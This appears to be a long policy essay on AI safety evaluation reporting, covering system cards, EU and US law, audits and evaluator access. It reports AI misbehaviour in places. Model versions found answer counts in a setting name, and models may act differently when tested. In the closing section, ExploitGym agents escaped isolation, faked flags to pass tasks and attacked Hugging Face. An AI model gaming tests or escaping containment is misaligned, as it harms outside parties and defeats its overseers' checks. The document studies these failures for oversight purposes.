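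The card gives more information about the test questions than a score alone would, but it doesn't meet STREAM's criterion for example questions. OpenAI explains, for instance, that the TroubleshootingBench questions came from scientists who wrote out procedures they had used themselves and then introduced mistakes. The card doesn't quote any question from the four troubleshooting tests, even with the sensitive words removed.

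The descriptions of elicitation are less detailed. OpenAI reports that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound on what the model could do. For some of the design tests, it lists the tools the model had, such as Python and web search. It tested a version of the model without the usual refusals on these tasks, which makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. But the descriptions don't include the prompts, token limits or number of attempts.

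Readers can sometimes tell from a score that a test's description is incomplete. A score of 41.36% on 108 questions is about 44.67 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't explain which it did, or who or what marked the short answers.

The card comes closest to filling the third gap, the conditions for a different conclusion. OpenAI gives a numerical threshold for every current test and bases its Critical verdict on Astra exceeding none of the four. It doesn't specify how many Astra would have had to exceed to change the verdict, though a reader might infer that one would be enough. OpenAI calls the design thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

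### Retired tests and corrected scores

OpenAI is also retiring two older design tests and has introduced three new ones, which could look suspicious alongside a new model. It reports that it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published the results of the retired tests one last time. Readers can therefore check whether it dropped a test because the result was alarming, though only a dated plan would prove when it made the decision.

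One of the retired tests shows that scores alone can be misleading about a model's capability. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Astra look less capable. Transcripts revealed that some interim versions had found the number of correct answers in the name of a software setting, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI cites this flaw as one reason it abandoned the test.

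OpenAI has revised the card since its release, according to the card's change log. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier run. Anyone quoting a figure from the card should therefore give the date of the version they used. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch.

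The evidence may also be in another document. Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk, so readers need the Fable 5 report to check that earlier judgement. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to a separate August 2026 risk report for more about its increased uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. Cross-references save repetition, but evidence in another document wouldn't count under STREAM's single-document rule.

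Longer reports aren't necessarily more useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, which he calls giant doorstops. But in his review *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". More pages about saturated tests wouldn't help, but Anthropic could make its staff's judgement of the model easier to check by publishing the questions it asked them, their answers, and how many would have had to disagree to change the verdict.

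### Reporting across 5,816 models

The studies above cover a handful of carefully chosen reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at public reporting on AI benchmarks in general, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. They began with 748 papers on how to evaluate AI and selected 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards. From these they extracted 730 recommendations, which they condensed into a reporting framework. They then built a database that combines published scores with information about the models and benchmarks, and gives readers four signals:

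- Reproducibility: whether basic settings needed to run the test again are available.
- Completeness: how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available.
- Provenance: whether the developer or somebody else reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability: whether results differ between setups or between the organisations reporting them.

Unlike STREAM, the system does not assign grades. Researchers can see which fields are missing, while a simpler view for policymakers might show a warning that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

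The database contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The limit on output length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For agent tasks, information about the evaluation plan and its limits was always missing. The median benchmark had three of 28 description fields filled in (10.7%), and no benchmark had a link to a pre-registered plan.

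These figures probably exaggerate how little developers disclose. Reuel and colleagues collected many results from leaderboards and existing databases, so their records could be missing a setting that a developer mentioned in an appendix. They had matching descriptive cards, which explain a benchmark's purpose and design, for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and its low score may reflect gaps in the database more than what the benchmark's creators documented. Still, people who rely on these collections can't see the missing information there, even if it was published elsewhere.

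In the one direct comparison, developers documented less than outsiders. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both groups, developers' database entries included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. This comparison would also understate what developers document if they tend to put their settings in long reports instead of databases.

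Outsiders also rarely repeat a result. Of the pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had results from only one party, so a result can look reliable simply because no other result contradicts it. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% cut-off in 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same metric. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the cut-off ignores how precise each score is.

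### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. Publishing test questions can be dangerous and can contaminate later tests. A developer may also worry that describing successful prompts would help attackers or give competitors expensive findings for free. Reed and colleagues offer several of these reasons as possible explanations for the gaps they found, but don't claim to know the companies' actual reasons.

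Most of these problems have partial solutions. A developer can remove a pathogen's name from a sample question and still show how difficult the question is. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example with nearly all the biology blacked out and a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Publishing one question also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing all of them.

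Companies often write their reports under intense time pressure, while several internal teams and outside evaluators are still finishing their work. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template and argue that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. Outside evaluators could also fill in the parts they know best. Some omissions are hard to justify even with a tight deadline, because details such as the number of questions and the experts' scores are often in the benchmark's original paper and take minutes to copy.

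The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests sorting information by how widely it is safe to share. The first tier is public and includes the research question, the general method, sample tasks, the main results and the study's limitations. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, and includes detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat. The third is for the developer and others directly responsible for safeguards, and includes specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets.

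For the cooking assistant, the developer could tell the public that testers had obtained a dessert recipe and roughly how long it took. It would describe the testers' methods to trusted researchers, but keep the exact prompt private until it had fixed the weakness. The Forum also suggests that a developer could share a vulnerability more widely after a set period, such as 12 months.

Elicitation, which the Forum calls model enhancement, was the hardest item to place. Many of the experts it consulted wanted the details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the Forum put them in the second tier. As a compromise, a developer could publish the number of hours it spent or the general kind of tools it used. Knowing whether a developer spent an hour or a month would help readers, but they still couldn't tell whether the prompts were any good, which may be what they most need to know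 when assessing a rule-out claim.

Some experts therefore want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. If the claim is correct, the details should also be less dangerous to publish. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

This approach makes sense for security, but it can skew the public record. If developers publish full methods after reassuring results and only a summary after alarming ones, the record will contain far more detail about the tests with reassuring results. Readers also can't easily tell whether a detail was left out because it is hazardous, commercially valuable or embarrassing. A developer could reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details it will publish whatever the result, and which it will show only to a third party.

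STREAM allows a developer to omit a sensitive detail from its report without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes an attestation from that body in the report. For elicitation, the body might confirm that it had seen the prompts and settings and that they followed good practice. The attestation should specify what the body saw and which claims it confirms, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean reading a summary or checking every transcript.

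### Late and missing reports

A developer can also publish its report late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April, saying that the March version was experimental. The more detailed report that Reed and colleagues assessed followed on 27 June.

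Both explanations depend on categories that the companies define themselves. A model below the frontier may well need less testing, but readers need some test results to check that it is below the frontier. "Experimental" is a reasonable label for a version that a few hundred testers use, but much less reasonable for one open to the public. A late report means that people used the model for weeks without knowing what the tests had found, though the developer may have had the results before the release.

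OpenAI was quicker with Astra, publishing the system card on the day the release began. It had already described some of its preparations and promised more details of its testing in the card. Even so, outside researchers couldn't look for weak tests or missing details in the card before the rollout started. If a problem is found after release, a developer can still restrict access or improve the safeguards when the model runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has released for download.

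## What do laws and official guidance require?

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, neither the European Union nor any American state had a law in force that required one. The EU's AI Act has since begun to apply to the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the companies that build them. All these laws require developers to assess or disclose risks, but none prescribes a particular test.

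### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, this category currently covers models trained with more than $10^{25}$ basic arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(a) requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming. These requirements have applied since 2 August 2025.

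It is hard for a testing protocol to be both standard and up to date. A protocol becomes standard when many people agree on it, which usually takes years, while the best testing methods can change within months. For example, a developer that kept using the virology test format OpenAI chose for o3 would have had more consistent results, but from a less informative test.

There are also few standards to follow. In January 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". If "standardised" meant following a formal standard for testing dangerous capabilities, no developer could comply, so a court would probably avoid that reading. But if any script a company uses for all its own models counts as standardised, the word adds very little to the duty.

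The Act doesn't define "standardised protocols". The term can sensibly be read as requiring developers to write their tests down and apply them consistently, using shared tools where good ones exist. The wording doesn't require them to settle a test's design before seeing the results. The Act explicitly requires developers to document adversarial testing, a requirement that suits work testers have to improvise.

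### Formal standards

Under Article 55, regulators must presume that a developer complies with a duty if it follows a "harmonised" standard covering that duty. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Until one exists, developers can rely on an official code of practice.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, and even that work is late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are still missing.

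The international bodies ISO and IEC have done more to standardize AI testing in general. Their 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into categories. They have also been developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems, which is planned to include a part on red teaming. Standards like these can give testers a common vocabulary and a list of steps, but they don't specify which tasks a model must fail before its developer can claim that it lacks a dangerous capability.

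### What the Code of Practice adds

For now, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign, so Meta must comply with the Act in other ways.

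The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET overstates the Code's legal effect by describing it as offering a "presumption of conformity".

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities.

| Quality | Meaning | Ways a developer might show it |
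|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible in the test setting, with no flaws in the method that could undermine it. | Large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test items out of training data, close reading of transcripts |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. | Recording how the test environment differs from the real world, and how varied it is |
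| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results. | Having an independent team repeat the test, or giving the data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models |

The misnamed file in Intercode was a failure of internal validity, because the models lost points for the testers' mistake. A customer-service model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has a problem with external validity. The Code's definition of reproducibility covers only rerunning the same code, which wouldn't reveal a mistake like the misnamed file.

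The methods in the last column are only examples, so two signatories could test the same capability in very different ways and both comply. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detailed advice on the three qualities, covering uplift studies as well as benchmarks, but it isn't binding.

The Code sets firmer requirements for elicitation. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers could, and give the model tools similar to those it will have in use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A developer that got a low score by using a clumsy prompt would therefore breach the Code, even if it had planned the prompt in advance and recorded it carefully.

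The Code also requires signatories to include open-ended testing in a rigorous assessment, to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. During development, signatories can run lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, but they must carry out a full assessment before release.

### Outside evaluators and the way around them

Appendix 3 requires developers to use qualified, independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give them enough access, information and time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, although the 20-day figure is a guideline and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer.

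A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

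This exemption saves work on minor updates, but it gives developers a reason to prefer low scores. It also depends heavily on what counts as negligible. If two models are equally capable and the developer runs five independent tests, the new model will beat the old one on at least one of them about 97% of the time by luck alone, so a developer that allowed no margin would almost never qualify. Choosing the margin after seeing the scores could make it too easy to qualify. The Code also lets developers disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Claude Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and deciding whether a result like that meets the condition would take a good deal of judgement.

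### Records for the regulator

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks. The report must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human scores where possible. The requirement to include all relevant results prohibits selective reporting, as in the earlier example of a developer that runs a test ten times and publishes the lowest score. All ten scores would be relevant, so leaving nine out would breach the Code, but the AI Office would still need some way to learn that the other nine existed.

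The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what the questions look like, but too few to find most faults. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they studied showed what the questions look like. If a model exploits a flaw in the scoring in 5% of runs, five random samples will miss it 77% of the time, and the regulator would need about 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the developer has to keep them.

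Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues had found this information missing too. But a developer can write these conditions after it has the results, when it knows which ones its model already satisfies.

Developers face some limits on changing risk thresholds for convenience. They must define measurable thresholds in a written framework and confirm the framework at least two weeks before release. They can update it later, but must explain the change in a dated changelog and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. The AI Office can then compare the date of a change with the dates of the tests.

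Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. Signatories only have to publish summaries of this material, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as too little for outsiders to scrutinise a company's safety practices.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Developers had a year before the Commission could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm.

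The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

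ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that in early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the Act requires the use of outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, and the Act's preamble refers to external testing only "as appropriate". The explicit requirement is in the voluntary Code.

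Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption matters less for the evaluations themselves, because once a developer sells a model in the EU, the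 Commission can ask it to show how it tested the model before release.

Checking those answers takes skilled people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The law firm CMS describes draft rules that would let the Commission appoint independent experts and give them access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

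### Three questions about the American rules

The American laws rely on developers' own procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official summary on CalMatters. The framework must describe how the company approaches matters such as setting risk thresholds and incorporating national standards.

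A description of an approach can be much vaguer than an evaluation protocol. Suppose the railway company from the earlier example had to write such a framework for its journey-planning chatbot. It could promise to test the chatbot on "a representative set of problems with appropriate elicitation" without committing to 75 held-out problems, three attempts at each or a pass mark of 50%. If it later used ten easy problems, a regulator would have to argue about what "representative" and "appropriate" mean.

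| Measure | Must the procedure be written? | Must the developer follow it? | Must anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The general approach, but not a protocol for each test | Yes, with civil penalties for breaking its own framework | No outside audit, though the attorney general can enforce the law |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | As in California | No outside audit |
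| SB 315, Illinois | As in California | Yes | Yes, an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| SB 813, California bill (2025 version) | Left to state-approved private bodies | Only by developers that seek certification | Yes, for certified developers |
| AB 1405, California bill (2025 version) | No | No | It regulates auditors but doesn't require audits |
| White House accord | It covers internal controls | Voluntary | It covers outside auditors, but is voluntary |

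Violating SB 53 can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). That is far below the EU's maximum. But California can penalise a company for breaking a specific promise it wrote itself, which may be easier to prove than a failure to reflect the state of the art.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further on testing by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. New York later amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. The firm expects them to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer their leading models throughout the country.

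Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of developers. Cooley (2026) contrasts this "independent verification" with the self-reporting that the other American laws and parts of the AI Act rely on. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The audits begin a year later and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so does the duty to have a safety framework. The audits verify that a developer has complied with its own framework, as Freeman Mathis & Gary explained before the governor signed the bill, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

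The two California bills addressed who should do the checking. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and that certified developers get some protection if sued for harm. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it. But an organisation that depends on developers for business might be tempted to set easy standards. AB 1405 proposed that people who audit AI systems register with the state, which could have helped the state exclude auditors who break the rules.

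There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation and its relations with the government.

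### The courts' approach to expert methods

American courts have long had to decide whether a technique needs fixed standards before anyone can rely on its results. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Lower courts had rejected their experts' analysis because other scientists didn't generally accept the method. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance wasn't essential, and that judges should also consider whether the technique has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, and whether standards control its operation.

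The Court called this inquiry flexible. Operating standards are one factor in admitting expert evidence, and a technique without them can still be admissible if, for instance, it has a low and well-established error rate.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court applied the same reasoning to experts who rely on experience. A tyre analyst had concluded, mainly by looking at and feeling a burst tyre, that a defect had caused the accident. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and the Supreme Court agreed because nothing showed that his particular method could reliably answer the question in that case. The Court didn't object to inspecting tyres by sight and touch in general.

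Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 couldn't replace its research staff also relied on experience. On the Court's reasoning, the lack of a fixed procedure wouldn't be enough to dismiss that judgement, but Anthropic would have to show that its employees' impressions are a reliable way to tell whether the model could replace those staff.

In a trial, the other side can usually examine an expert's data, question the expert under oath and call its own witnesses. A reader of a system card can do none of this, which is a reason to expect more documentation from developers than from experts in court. The courts' burden of proof would still suit developers' claims well. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert has to show that the expert's method is probably reliable. A developer making a rule-out claim could bear the same burden, so that missing information counts against the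 claim.

### Early rules or vague duties

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that waiting to legislate could leave society exposed to serious risks, but acting prematurely could entrench ineffective policies. A testing law written in 2024 might have required SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty questions OpenAI exposed in 2026, or capped a hacking test at 10 million tokens, even though models were still improving at much larger budgets. Developers would then have had to spend scarce time on a weak test, and might have treated passing it as proof of safety.

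Vague duties are hard to enforce. Suppose a developer stops a hacking test at 2.5 million tokens and claims that its model is harmless. To fine the developer under Article 55, the Commission would have to show that the state of the art at the time required a larger token budget. The developer could cite the International Network's joint exercise, where a larger budget hardly improved performance. The Commission could cite the UK institute's cyber ranges, where it did, and the dispute could continue until after the model is retired.

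The Code makes such a case easier because it requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. The Commission could ask what budget an attacker would have and whether the developer had tested with that budget. But signing the Code is voluntary, and judging what a realistic attacker would do still takes expertise.

SB 53 avoids much of this argument by letting developers write their own rules and then holding them to those rules. Carnegie's report presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policies while government bodies verify what companies claim. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A prosecutor could much more easily prove a breach of a framework with exact token limits and pass marks than of one that promises "appropriate" testing, so a careful lawyer might advise against including such specifics.

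Requiring developers to keep records carries much less risk of locking in a bad method than requiring them to use a particular test. A law could require developers to log every run, the exact model version, the prompts, the token limit and any change to the scoring, whatever test they use. These records would have been as useful for a multiple-choice quiz in 2023 as for a simulated network in 2026. A regulator could also prove a violation by finding a run that the developer had left out, without first deciding which method is best.

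Records can't make a poor test good, so regulators would still have to judge the test method at some point. They could keep only the general duty in the statute and put the detailed requirements in guidance that they revise every few months. The EU has done something similar with Article 55 and the Code. If it had made the duty wait for harmonised standards, Article 55 would still not apply.

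## What can an audit of an evaluation establish?

An audit of a safety evaluation can involve three separate checks. In a compliance check, the auditor compares the plan, the logs and the report to see whether the developer did what it claims. In a rerun, the auditor repeats the test to see whether the result recurs. In a method review, the auditor asks whether the test could support the developer's claim even if carried out perfectly. The yearly audits that Illinois will require are mostly compliance checks against a developer's own framework.

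Suppose an auditor checks the railway company's report that its chatbot solved 38% of the journey problems. She checks that the logs contain 225 attempts at the 75 held-out problems, all by the version of the chatbot named in the plan. She also checks that none of those problems appear in the tuning records and that the report mentions every departure from the plan. This could expose an invented score, an undisclosed change to the pass mark or another 225 attempts that the company left out. It would not reveal that the company's best prompt was a clumsy one, because the records would still be in order.

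Before rerunning the evaluation, the auditor has to decide how close the two scores should be. With the variances assumed earlier, two runs conducted honestly on the same 75 problems should usually score within about 6 points of each other. If she writes 75 new problems of the same kind, the scores may differ by up to about 14 points by chance alone. A ten-point gap would need an explanation if she reused the company's problems, but not if she wrote her own.

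Rerunning an evaluation will usually catch a lucky score, but it often misses a mistake that the rerun repeats. In the earlier 100-item example, a developer could clear a dangerous model by reporting the lowest of ten scores, but the model would fail an independent rerun 87% of the time. If the developer got its low score with the clumsy prompt, the dangerous model would pass a rerun with the same prompt 82% of the time, and the audit would seem to confirm a misleading result.

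A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied whom the model believed it was talking to. Models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously, though the effects were small on average.

A method review could catch a clumsy prompt, for instance if the reviewer tries better ones. The review depends on judgements about how attackers work and how well a proxy task represents a threat, so two competent reviewers may disagree. A reviewer who reads only the plan also won't learn whether the developer followed it.

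Only the compliance check requires a written procedure. Without one, the auditor could confirm from the log that 40 attempts at ten problems took place, but she would have no required number to compare them with. She could still repeat the attempts and judge whether they support the claim. A brief for exploratory testing, like the one for the cooking assistant, allows some compliance checking, because she can verify that four testers spent ten hours each and that the decoys were in place.

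Much outside testing involves none of these checks. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a developer's claims as one purpose of third-party assessments, along with adding methodological independence and supplementing the developer's expertise. An outside biologist who runs a new test supplements the developer's work but may never look at the developer's tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) says that audits can serve their purpose only if the underlying evaluations are technically rigorous and inform decisions.

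### The rats at Industrial Bio-Test

Toxicology adopted compliance checks after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest commercial laboratories in the United States that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Regulators relied on its reports and rarely asked for the records behind them. In 1976, Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of a rat study of an arthritis drug and went to see the raw data. Some entries read only "TBD", short for "too badly decomposed", because rats had died and rotted before anyone examined them.

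Nobody could have learned this from the laboratory's finished reports. The Environmental Protection Agency later found most of the laboratory's key pesticide studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud.

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which took effect in 1979. The OECD adopted similar principles in 1981. Under the American rules, a laboratory must write and approve a plan covering each study's purpose and methods. If the plan changes, the scientist in charge must record, sign and date the reason. Staff must write down observations promptly and correct mistakes without hiding the original entry. The laboratory then archives the raw data, the plan, the final report and most specimens.

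Each laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study they inspect. They inspect the work while it is going on, check that the final report matches the raw data, and sign a statement listing their inspections. Government inspectors also visit, because the unit's members still work for the laboratory.

The quality assurance unit keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory and its current status. An inspector can use it to look for studies that the laboratory started but never reported. An AI developer could keep a similar list of every evaluation it starts on a model, including those it abandons. An auditor could then compare the list with server records, which would make it much harder for the developer to run a test ten times and report only one of the runs.

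GLP doesn't ensure that a study can answer its question. In 2009, John Peterson Myers and a large group of other scientists criticised regulators for giving too much weight to a few industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, because those studies followed GLP. Bisphenol A was a concern because it acts like the hormone oestrogen, but one of the studies used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen. The scientist who led the studies defended her methods. If the critics were right, using those rats had the same effect as using a clumsy prompt, because a reassuring result was likely whether or not the danger was real. A quality assurance unit could have inspected the study every day and found no breach of GLP.

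### What outside evaluators get to see

The FDA could demand Industrial Bio-Test's raw data, but outside evaluators of AI models usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the level below.

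| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including with safeguards off | Assertions about the results, such as yes-or-no statements | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Train the model further on chosen data, and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
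| AL3, white-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access to the model mainly improves the evaluator's own tests. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. A black-box tester needs many attempts to estimate that figure, while someone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer may need only one. White-box methods have exposed hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance in openly available models. Outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on the leading private models when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

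For a compliance check, the column on information matters more. An auditor has to compare the plan with the logs, so she would need the transcripts, which are available only at AL3. At AL1 she has to rely on the developer's assurances. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can mix levels, so a developer could give an auditor full transcripts without giving her access to the model's internals.

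Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with grey-box access might work out details of a model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2, because evaluators can work on site or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. They based their levels on public information and acknowledge that actual access may differ from what companies disclose.

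Reported evaluation periods have often been far shorter than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators test a different version from the one customers get.

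### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident shows how much outsiders can learn from logs. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

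The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established which agent had set up the board, on the evening of 8 July, and how the attack grew out of attempts to cheat. To pass a task, an agent had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. The agents soon learned to calculate the flags without breaking in. But their instructions allowed only one route to each flag, and they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check their transcripts. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

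OpenAI had never set up such a grader. An agent could have submitted a calculated flag and passed. An auditor doing a compliance check on ExploitGym scores would look for this kind of gap between the stated rules and the scoring software. A method review would have found a different fault. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route, so even a perfect hacker would fail many tasks.

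The investigators also learned how much an audit depends on who selects the logs. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. To check whether these were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

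Several things remained beyond their reach:

- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only request data.
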